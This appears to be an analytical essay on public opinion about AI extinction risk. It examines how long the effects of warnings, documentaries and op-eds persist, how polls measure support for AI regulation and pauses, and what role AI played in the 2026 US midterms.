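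The researchers also estimated how much negative coverage each person had seen, based on 2,056 articles and people's reports of which news outlets they used. People whose outlets ran more stories about ChatGPT heard of it sooner, but the tone of the stories had no detectable effect on what people thought of it. The estimate is crude because the researchers didn't know which articles each person had read. They also removed people who said they had heard of ChatGPT and later said they hadn't, because answering "no" let people skip questions. The study therefore can't measure forgetting.

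*A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2025) has the best timing. It used Finnish survey data from 2021 to 2024 on what people thought of AI in twelve fields, including medicine, the defence forces and dating services.

The survey's first two rounds took place before ChatGPT's release. *AI as an Artist?* (Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,226 people answered in 2021 and 828 of them answered again in 2022. Cvetkovic and colleagues report 4,904 observations, exactly four for each of the original 1,226. Since a third of the original group skipped the second round, some observations must come from elsewhere, perhaps from people who joined later. Their study focuses on why some people like AI more than others, and its summary doesn't report whether people liked AI less on average after ChatGPT.

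Another Finnish panel, on AI at work, finished its fourth round in April 2026 and kept 68% of its original participants, according to WorkAI (2026). A fifth round would show how the same workers' views changed after that summer's incidents. None of these European panels is British, and none seems to have included a question about extinction. In the United States, Annenberg interviewed people twice, four months apart, and also did not ask about extinction.

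### Where the "about half" figure comes from

Campaigners sometimes say that about half of a measured effect persists. The Existential Risk Observatory said this in the summary of its first test of articles and videos, though it acknowledged that it had not studied duration itself. It gave no source in the summary, but the claim closely matches the result of Coppock (2017), *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*.

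Coppock, a political scientist, ran 18 survey experiments, most of them replications of other researchers' work. People read or watched something, answered questions straight away, and answered the same questions again about ten days later. The topics included gun control, immigration, free trade and the minimum wage, but not AI. For each experiment Coppock divided the later effect by the first one:

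$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{effect after ten days}}{\text{effect straight afterwards}}$$

The average was 44%, with a standard error of 2 points. The experiments varied enormously around it:

| What people saw | Share of the effect left after about ten days | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Research evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime | 93% | 8 points |
| Videos for or against raising the minimum wage | 62% | 6 |
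| Newspaper opinion pieces on five policies | 52% | 3 |
| What most economists think about a policy | 15% | 4 |
| A gun control question worded around safety or rights | −6% | 32 |

The last figure means that no effect was detectable by the second interview.

Coppock had predicted much of this pattern. In his model, an opinion is a weighted sum of the considerations a person has in mind:

$$\text{opinion} = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots$$

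Here each $c$ is a consideration, such as "this policy would cost jobs", and each $w$ is the weight a person gives it. A reminder raises the weight on something the person already believes, and the weight soon falls back. New information adds another consideration, which may stay. Coppock sorted the experiments by how far they relied on each process. The effects he expected to fade quickly kept 18% of their original size, the middle group kept 34%, and those he expected to last kept 58%. After seeing the results, he would have changed his predictions for three of the experiments, but he kept the original predictions in the analysis.

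If the model holds for AI, the effect of a picture of Skynet should fade quickly, because it reminds people of something they already know. The effect of an argument they have never heard should last longer. The result for economists suggests that the effects of open letters may not last, since their main content is often that eminent people are worried. But people who learn for the first time that the heads of AI companies fear their own products may treat that as new information, in which case the effect should last longer.

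Coppock found no relation between the size of an effect and the share of it that remained later, so the article that frightens people most in a before-and-after test won't necessarily have the most lasting effect.

"About half" may also be too high for the general public. Fifteen of the experiments used people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Coppock ran three of the replications both there and on a nationally representative sample. The three effects kept 49%, 60% and 22% of their original size on Mechanical Turk, but 12%, 21% and 28% in the national sample. Weighted by precision, the averages are about 40% and 22%. The gap is just under two standard errors, so it could be chance, but it matters here because the tests of AI warnings also relied heavily on paid online participants.

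### After a month, and after several

Coppock questioned the readers of the opinion pieces a third time, 30 days after reading. The effect had fallen to 52% of its original size by day 10 and was still 50% on day 30. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby put the shift at about half a point on a seven-point scale, lasting at least a month. The pieces hardly affected opinions on other issues.

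The effects of chatbot conversations about political issues seem to fade somewhat faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked with an AI system for about nine minutes on average, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Much less remained after a longer interval in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). When researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the effect of the AI conversations had dropped from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

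These experiments suggest that effects fade quickly at first and then more slowly, though they used different topics and materials and so don't measure a single rate of decline. A survey would probably still find an effect a week after a warning, but might not after half a year.

### One warning, and one a month

Suppose that a warning raises someone's perceived probability of extinction by 6 points, about the average rise at the Harvard talk, and that half of the effect disappears every ten days. After $t$ days the remaining effect is

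$$6 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/10}$$

That leaves 3 points after ten days, 1.5 after twenty and 0.75 after thirty. If the person gets another warning every thirty days, each arrives when one-eighth of the previous one is left. In the long run, the effect just after a warning is

$$6 + \frac{6}{8} + \frac{6}{64} + \dots = \frac{6}{1 - \frac{1}{8}} \approx 6.9$$

and it falls to about 0.9 before the next. A monthly warning therefore barely builds on the one before.

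The effects of the opinion pieces faded differently, so we can also assume that half of the effect disappears in the first ten days and the rest is permanent.

| Situation | Half lost every ten days | Half lost once, the rest stays |
|---|---|---|
| One warning, after 10 days | 3 points | 3 points |
| One warning, after 30 days | 0.75 | 3 |
| A warning every 30 days for a year, 30 days after the last | 0.9 | 36 |

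A 36-point rise from a year of monthly warnings is not believable, since it would take someone from 50% to 86%. Later warnings must add less than the first, which fits the Harvard result that people who already knew the arguments well moved less than people who knew little.

It is hard to test whether the effects of repeated messages add up. *Dynamic Persuasion* reports experiments in which the effect of one short article or clip lasted up to a week, but the researchers concluded that detecting a build-up from several messages would take an unrealistic number of participants. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* hints that the effects may not add up. Some people's ordinary conversations gave the chatbot more openings to argue for or against a universal basic income, but their opinions moved no more than anyone else's. This evidence is indirect because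 the researchers predicted the number of openings from earlier conversations and didn't vary it themselves.

### Films about nuclear war and climate change

Researchers have studied three films about other catastrophes much more closely than any film about AI.

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on 20 November 1983. The political scientist William Adams and colleagues polled people just before and after it aired and found little change in opinions on nuclear policy. Most Americans had probably settled their views after nearly forty years of living with nuclear weapons, and the network followed the film with a debate among well-known guests. People may have known less about existential risk from AI when ChatGPT came out, which would make a film about it more persuasive, but this advantage shrinks as the subject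 becomes familiar.

*An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary, is more similar to *The AI Doc*. The psychologist Jessica Nolan found that people who had just watched it knew more about global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to cut their emissions. A month later, they had not necessarily acted on this willingness.

The economist Grant Jacobsen measured behaviour directly, using purchases of carbon offsets (payments for cutting emissions elsewhere). In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by about 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to areas farther away. The two kinds of area had similar patterns at other times, which makes it less likely that cinemas had chosen greener places. But there was little evidence that people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later. An offset is a cheap purchase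 that a worried viewer can make the same evening. Someone worried about AI has no obvious equivalent, so a film about AI might change behaviour less even if it caused as much concern.

*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) is a disaster film in which climate change brings on a sudden ice age. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after its release and found that viewers were more concerned about global warming than non-viewers. Only about one adult in ten had seen it, too few to move national opinion much. In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema-goers before and after the film. Viewers became more concerned about climate change but thought extreme events caused by it were less likely than before. In later discussion groups, the extra concern seemed to have worn off.

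The British result shows that measuring only concern can miss a film's other effects. A spectacular film about AI could likewise frighten viewers while making extinction seem like fiction. *The AI Doc* is a documentary, so its effects will probably be closer to those of the climate documentary.

### How opinion can stay changed

Americans' opinion of AI has not returned to where it was before ChatGPT. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share who are mainly concerned is still at its 2023 level. The effect of each warning could still fade within weeks, because people keep encountering new ones.

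In the example with a warning every thirty days, each person's estimate rises and falls. A poll that reaches people at random points in the month would find an average rise of

$$\frac{1}{30} \times 6 \times \frac{10}{\ln 2} \approx 2.9 \text{ points,}$$

and would find it every time, for as long as the warnings continued. If people met one every week, their estimates would stay between about 10 and 16 points above where they began, provided each warning still added 6. If the warnings stopped, the rise would mostly disappear within a month or two. The fall and recovery in YouGov's and Gallup's figures could have come about this way, as coverage thinned out and then picked up.

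Personal use of AI is another continuing influence, and it may work in the opposite direction. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after adjustment for party, age, education, income and other traits. In an analysis that included both use and how much people had heard about AI, only use predicted a less negative outlook. People who distrust AI may avoid it, which probably explains some of the gap.

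The Finnish panel partly addresses that problem by comparing the same people at different times. Cvetkovic and colleagues found that people viewed AI more positively at times when they felt technology connected them with others. Someone who uses a chatbot every day keeps getting new evidence about AI, whereas a film lasts two hours. But about 60% of heavy users in Annenberg's survey opposed new data centres in their area, nearly the same share as among people who never used AI.

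Party positions can sustain an opinion after people have forgotten what first prompted it. Once politicians disagree about a danger, their supporters hear the party's view repeatedly and would have to disagree with their own side to change their minds. Democrats and Republicans moved further apart on climate change in the years after *An Inconvenient Truth*, although the film, presented by a former Democratic vice-president, was only one of many possible causes. Coppock's experiment with party endorsements doesn't show how long the effect of a single endorsement lasts, because its estimate of persistence, −3%, has a standard error of 48 points.

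Political trust may also affect how long the effects last. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) analysed three rounds of a survey of 8,806 people in six European countries. People with more political trust, especially in the European Union, were consistently more positive about AI. These differences in trust are stable over time, so they could help return people to their usual view of AI after a week of frightening news.

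## Support for regulation and the importance people give to AI

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and a majority already did in 2020, when hardly anyone associated AI with human extinction. Warnings about existential risk can raise support for pausing AI development, at least in the minutes after people see them, but the evidence is limited and the size of the effect is uncertain. The importance people give to AI changed far more in 2026. In one survey series, the share who put AI among their top five issues tripled in ten months, though AI stayed well behind the cost of living.

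### How many people want more regulation

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from the progressive polling project Navigator Research. If Navigator questioned about 1,000 people each time, the rise is 2.8 standard errors assuming simple random samples, or about 2.2 with a design effect as large as Annenberg's. The rise is probably real, but small for a period that included *The AI Doc*, the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings.

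In the AP-NORC poll of late September, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 8% of adults thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties.

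Slowing AI development is more popular than stopping it. In a Quinnipiac University poll that gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also summarized its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

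*Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence* reports on the March 2020 survey that Bingaman, Brewer and their colleagues used for their work on pictures and viewing habits. A majority already favoured regulating AI, and few supported a ban. But only about 3% mentioned a takeover or the end of the world when asked what first came to mind about AI. People have plenty of other reasons to want rules, such as privacy, jobs and faked videos, so majority support for regulation doesn't show that most people accept the argument about extinction.

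### Little room to rise

High support makes it hard to detect the effect of a film or an article. Suppose a documentary persuades one in ten of the viewers who don't yet support a measure. If a share $p$ supported it beforehand, support among viewers rises by

$$0.10 \times (1 - p)$$

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. The documentary would add only 0.9 points to that figure, too few for an ordinary poll to detect. It would add 3.4 points on Navigator's question, where 66% already agreed, and 7.6 points on a question where only 24% did. In all three cases the film persuades the same share of the people who don't already agree, but a researcher who asked only about guardrails would conclude that it had no effect. This ceiling effect is one reason a flat trend in support is weak evidence that warnings failed.

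One way to leave room to measure a rise in support is to count only the strongest answer. In the April 2026 YouGov survey, 75% wanted AI to be more regulated, but only 48% chose "much more", so about half the public could still move up to that answer. Another way is to offer a middle option. In April 2023, YouGov found 58% support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The same month, the Existential Risk Observatory asked a similar question on Prolific and let people answer "maybe". 24% said yes and 37% said maybe. Together these make 61%, close to YouGov's figure, so a good part of the support for a pause was probably tentative.

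Pollsters can also mention a drawback, because people readily favour a policy that seems to have none. When Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were still in favour. But for the 64% of Americans who think AI is moving too fast, slower development is another reason to agree. A question that mentioned higher prices, lost investment or a Chinese lead would be harder to agree with. AP-NORC respondents did rate innovation and competition with China as less important than human control. About half called promoting innovation highly important and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But they rated each goal separately and didn't have to choose between them.

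Support is also less solid when a question is about a particular law. In YouGov's April survey, three-quarters of respondents wanted more regulation of AI. When asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, only 40% were opposed, 31% were in favour and 30% were not sure. These answers don't contradict each other, since some people who want strict rules may prefer a single national law. But they show that many people who want more regulation have no view on who should do the regulating.

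*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a better method, a choice experiment. Each person saw two imaginary proposals for regulating AI side by side and said which they preferred. The purpose of a proposal was either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation. Its makers were either government authorities or technology firms, and it applied either nationally or internationally. The weight people give to safety is then

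$$\text{share of safety proposals chosen} - \text{share of innovation proposals chosen}$$

Respondents can't agree with everything in such a task, so it avoids the usual ceiling effect. Researchers could use it to test a warning by first showing the warning to a random half of the sample, then checking whether the difference was larger in that half.

### Do worried people want stricter rules?

If worry drove support for regulation, the most anxious groups should want the most of it. Navigator's figures fit that only loosely:

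| Group | More anxious than hopeful about AI | Want more regulation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 66% |
| Democrats | 46% | 74% |
| Independents | 39% | 56% |
| Republicans | 34% | 61% |
| Frequent users of AI | 26% | 62% |

Independents are more anxious about AI than Republicans but less likely to want more regulation. Frequent users of AI are 14 points less anxious than the public as a whole, but only 4 points less likely to want more regulation. Even among people who say they love AI, 57% want more regulation. Support for regulation probably depends on general views about government as well as anxiety about AI, and it may also depend on people's experience of what AI products do.

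Surveys of individuals can't easily show whether worry about AI causes support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to predict support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems. The predictors were how much risk people saw in AI and how far they trusted the technology, its makers and the government. The researchers controlled for political orientation, education, income and how often people encountered AI or stories about it. The survey took place at one time, so any association could run in either direction or come from another attitude. For example, dislike of technology companies may lead someone both to favour restricting them and to describe their products as dangerous.

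*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend directly on which others, to study views of European Union rules. People who were interested in AI and searched for information about it knew more about the EU's rules, but this did not translate directly into support for legal requirements. One of the strongest predictors of support was whether people thought existing regulation was adequate. If that holds elsewhere, an article that only frightens its readers may build less support for regulation than one that also explains how few rules there are.

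### What a warning does to support for a pause

The Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 test is the most direct evidence on whether warnings change policy views. Before and after seeing one of the seven articles and videos, participants said whether AI laboratories should pause the training of systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and whether the US government should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

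| Question | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories should pause | Yes | 24% | 39% |
| | Yes or maybe | 61% | 73% |
| Government should impose a moratorium | Yes | 22% | 35% |
| | Yes or maybe | 56% | 69% |

The sample size is a little uncertain because the Observatory gives it as 300 in its account of these answers and as 350 in its account of the answers on concern. The second figure matches seven items with 50 people each. With either sample size, a 15-point rise is about four standard errors.

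To compare this with the effect on concern, the answers need a common scale. Count "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The average for a pause by the laboratories was then

$$0.24 + 0.5 \times 0.37 = 0.425$$

before and

$$0.39 + 0.5 \times 0.34 = 0.56$$

after, a rise of about 14% of the scale. The same calculation for a government moratorium gives 13%. Concern rose by 1.2 points out of 10 on average across the seven items, or 12% of its scale, and perceived probability rose by between 4 and 11 percentage points. Support for a pause therefore moved about as far as concern did. Treating "maybe" as exactly halfway is a convention, but any reasonable value gives a similar answer.

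These results don't show that concern caused the support for a pause, because several of the items argued for one outright. The CNN interview was about why AI experiments "must be paused", and the CNBC piece explained why AI needed a six-month pause. In each of the two groups that saw these items, 54% said the laboratories should pause, the highest share in the test. Participants could have accepted a recommendation from Stuart Russell or Gary Marcus without becoming much more afraid. Concern also rose in both Fox News groups, yet the Observatory reports that "yes" answers on a pause fell after the Fox News item. With 50 people in a group, one or two people could account for that fall, but it at least shows that concern and support for a pause don't have to rise together.

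Among people who wanted the laboratories to pause, the share who also supported a government-enforced moratorium rose from 70% before the warnings to 80% after. Among people who opposed a pause, about 85% also opposed a moratorium both before and after. The warnings seem to have persuaded more people to support a pause without softening the objections of those who stayed opposed.

Participants also rated how likely they would be to vote in a referendum on a pause, from 0 to 10. The mean rose by 1.5 points after the CNN interview and after Yudkowsky's article, by 1.2 after the CNBC item, and by only 0.1 after the Fox News article and 0.3 after the Fox News video. These ratings measure interest in the question rather than support for a pause, since someone certain to vote could vote against it. Stated intentions to vote in a hypothetical referendum also reveal little about real turnout.

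These figures, like the Observatory's others, come from a test without a control group. In YouGov's randomised comparison from the same month, reading the case for a pause raised support by about 3 points, compared with 12 points for "yes or maybe" in the Observatory's test. YouGov's text was brief, so a full article or interview may have a larger effect than 3 points, but the Observatory's 12 is probably too high. Young and Carpenter's experiment on autonomous weapons found no effect of the phrase "killer robots" on the public as a whole, but support for a ban was already high.

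Those tests all measured support for a policy immediately afterward. The best guide to how long the effect lasts is Coppock's study of opinion pieces, which argued for particular policies and still had about half their effect after a month. The Observatory's items that recommended a pause are more like those pieces than like a film.

### Believing in the danger and ranking it high

The poll that Jain described, in which 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI in their top two issues, also shows how little the two groups overlap. Since 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% of voters did both. That makes it possible to check whether the belief makes people more likely to give AI priority:

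$$\frac{2}{27} \approx 7\% \quad \text{of those who thought extinction likely, and} \quad \frac{6-2}{100-27} \approx 5\% \quad \text{of everyone else}$$

Voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to call AI a top issue. Because Jain's percentages are rounded, the share of the first group who did so could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%, so the belief may matter somewhat more than it appears to, or not at all. More than 85% of the voters who expected extinction put two other issues ahead of AI.

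Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until voters see effects in their own lives. He compared AI with abortion. Polls already showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned it. People may also tell a pollster that extinction is likely without having thought about it for long, or give priority only to problems they think a politician could solve. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Associated Press reporters interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, brought up *The Terminator* and its killer robots. But his main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks, and about AI in general he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His interview illustrates how someone can remember a film for decades without it becoming a reason to vote, though one interview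 can't show how common this is.

The importance people give to AI rose faster after the summer of 2026. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. AI was chosen by 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise for any issue that year. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the change from August to October is about six standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. In October AI was level with crime and taxes, but well behind the cost of living (61%), the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

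Support for regulation rose from 60% to 66% over the same ten months, while the importance people gave to AI tripled. This is partly because importance started so low that it had more room to grow. The difference also suggests that the events of 2026 did more to draw people's attention to an opinion they already held than to change it.

The polls can't separate the effects of those events. The August poll was taken after the break-in at Hugging Face, but most participants in that month's focus groups had not heard of it. The heads of AI companies gave their warnings in September, and the autumn election campaign was full of advertisements about technology. When Navigator asked people to choose their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, but that option covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the result doesn't show how many were worried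 about the threat to humanity.

The importance people give to AI in polls depends even more on the question than their concern does. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which voters could name any issue as the most important to their vote, and fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres. In an AP-NORC poll from the same month, 35% counted AI among the most important issues (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

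| Poll | What people could choose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October 2026 | One issue, in their own words | Under 0.5% (including data centres) |
| Puck, July 2026 | The biggest and second-biggest issue | 4% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Top two issues | 6% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Top five issues | 21% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Any number of important issues | 35% |

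The more issues poll respondents can choose, the more likely they are to choose AI. In October alone, the share choosing it ranged from under 0.5% to 35%. Both figures can be right because AI had become one of many issues people cared about, but almost nobody's main one. In the AP-NORC poll, 85% chose the economy and 64% the war with Iran. Polls taken in the same week could support headlines about either a "surge" in concern or voters' indifference.

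Ratings are higher still when people rate each issue separately, because they don't have to choose between issues. In Gallup's October survey of registered voters, 30% called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, against 47% for the situation in Iran, according to EconoTimes. Saad (2026) notes in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans did to most issues, so a high rating may partly reflect how keen a party's supporters were to vote.

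Even people who care about AI may find it hard to vote on it. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. When Navigator asked people to pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside the government and the industry, and 33% chose a new federal agency, but voters elect neither. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% in September preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but people who prefer such a candidate, other things being equal, would not necessarily leave their party to vote for one.

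### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November, and analysts disagree about how much AI contributed. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI did not decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that anger over data centres helped Democrats win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

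Some arithmetic favours Hashim. Quinnipiac's September poll had Democrats ahead by 12 points in the contest for the House. If 0.5% of voters had chosen on the basis of AI and every one of them had switched from a Republican to a Democrat, the lead would have grown by one point:

$$2 \times 0.5 = 1$$

That could decide a close race but not produce a national landslide. Chow's account could still be right, because an issue can add to voters' dissatisfaction even if they name another first. For example, someone who blames data centres for rising electricity bills might give "the cost of living" as their main concern.

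The clearest votes on AI were local ballot measures about data centres. Merchant (2026) counts 41 of them in *A generative election*, and all but one went against the data centres. Opponents had already organised in these places, so the results don't show how the whole country would have voted. The measures also weren't about dangerous AI. In PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, local critics complain of noise, falling property values, higher bills and the use of energy and water. A resident who voted for a moratorium for those reasons might have no opinion about superhuman machines.

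Hashim writes that safety-minded political action committees, which raise money to spend on campaigns, "won big" in the election. The industry's groups did badly. The industry-backed Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered. One lost race is very little evidence about what voters want. The safety groups' record is also hard to interpret, because they may have chosen to support likely winners, and any group that backed mostly Democrats would have done well. To measure the effect of their money, researchers would have to compare similar races with and without it.

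Tracing votes to a book, a film or a warning is harder still. Most of the documentary's potential audience could not stream it until September, the company heads issued their warnings that same month, and Merchant quotes a report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Voters encountered all of these within about eight weeks. The advertisements offer the best chance of a proper test, because campaigns buy airtime by television market. Researchers could compare neighbouring counties on either side of a market boundary, where people are similar but saw different advertisements, and check whether support for regulation or the importance people give to AI rose more on one side.

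Media coverage could also affect regulation without changing many votes. Hashim reports that some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches, and expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the one the last House considered, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Politicians who read the same warnings as the public could act on them because they were persuaded, thought voters cared, or no longer feared the industry's money. Polls of the public can't distinguish between these reasons.
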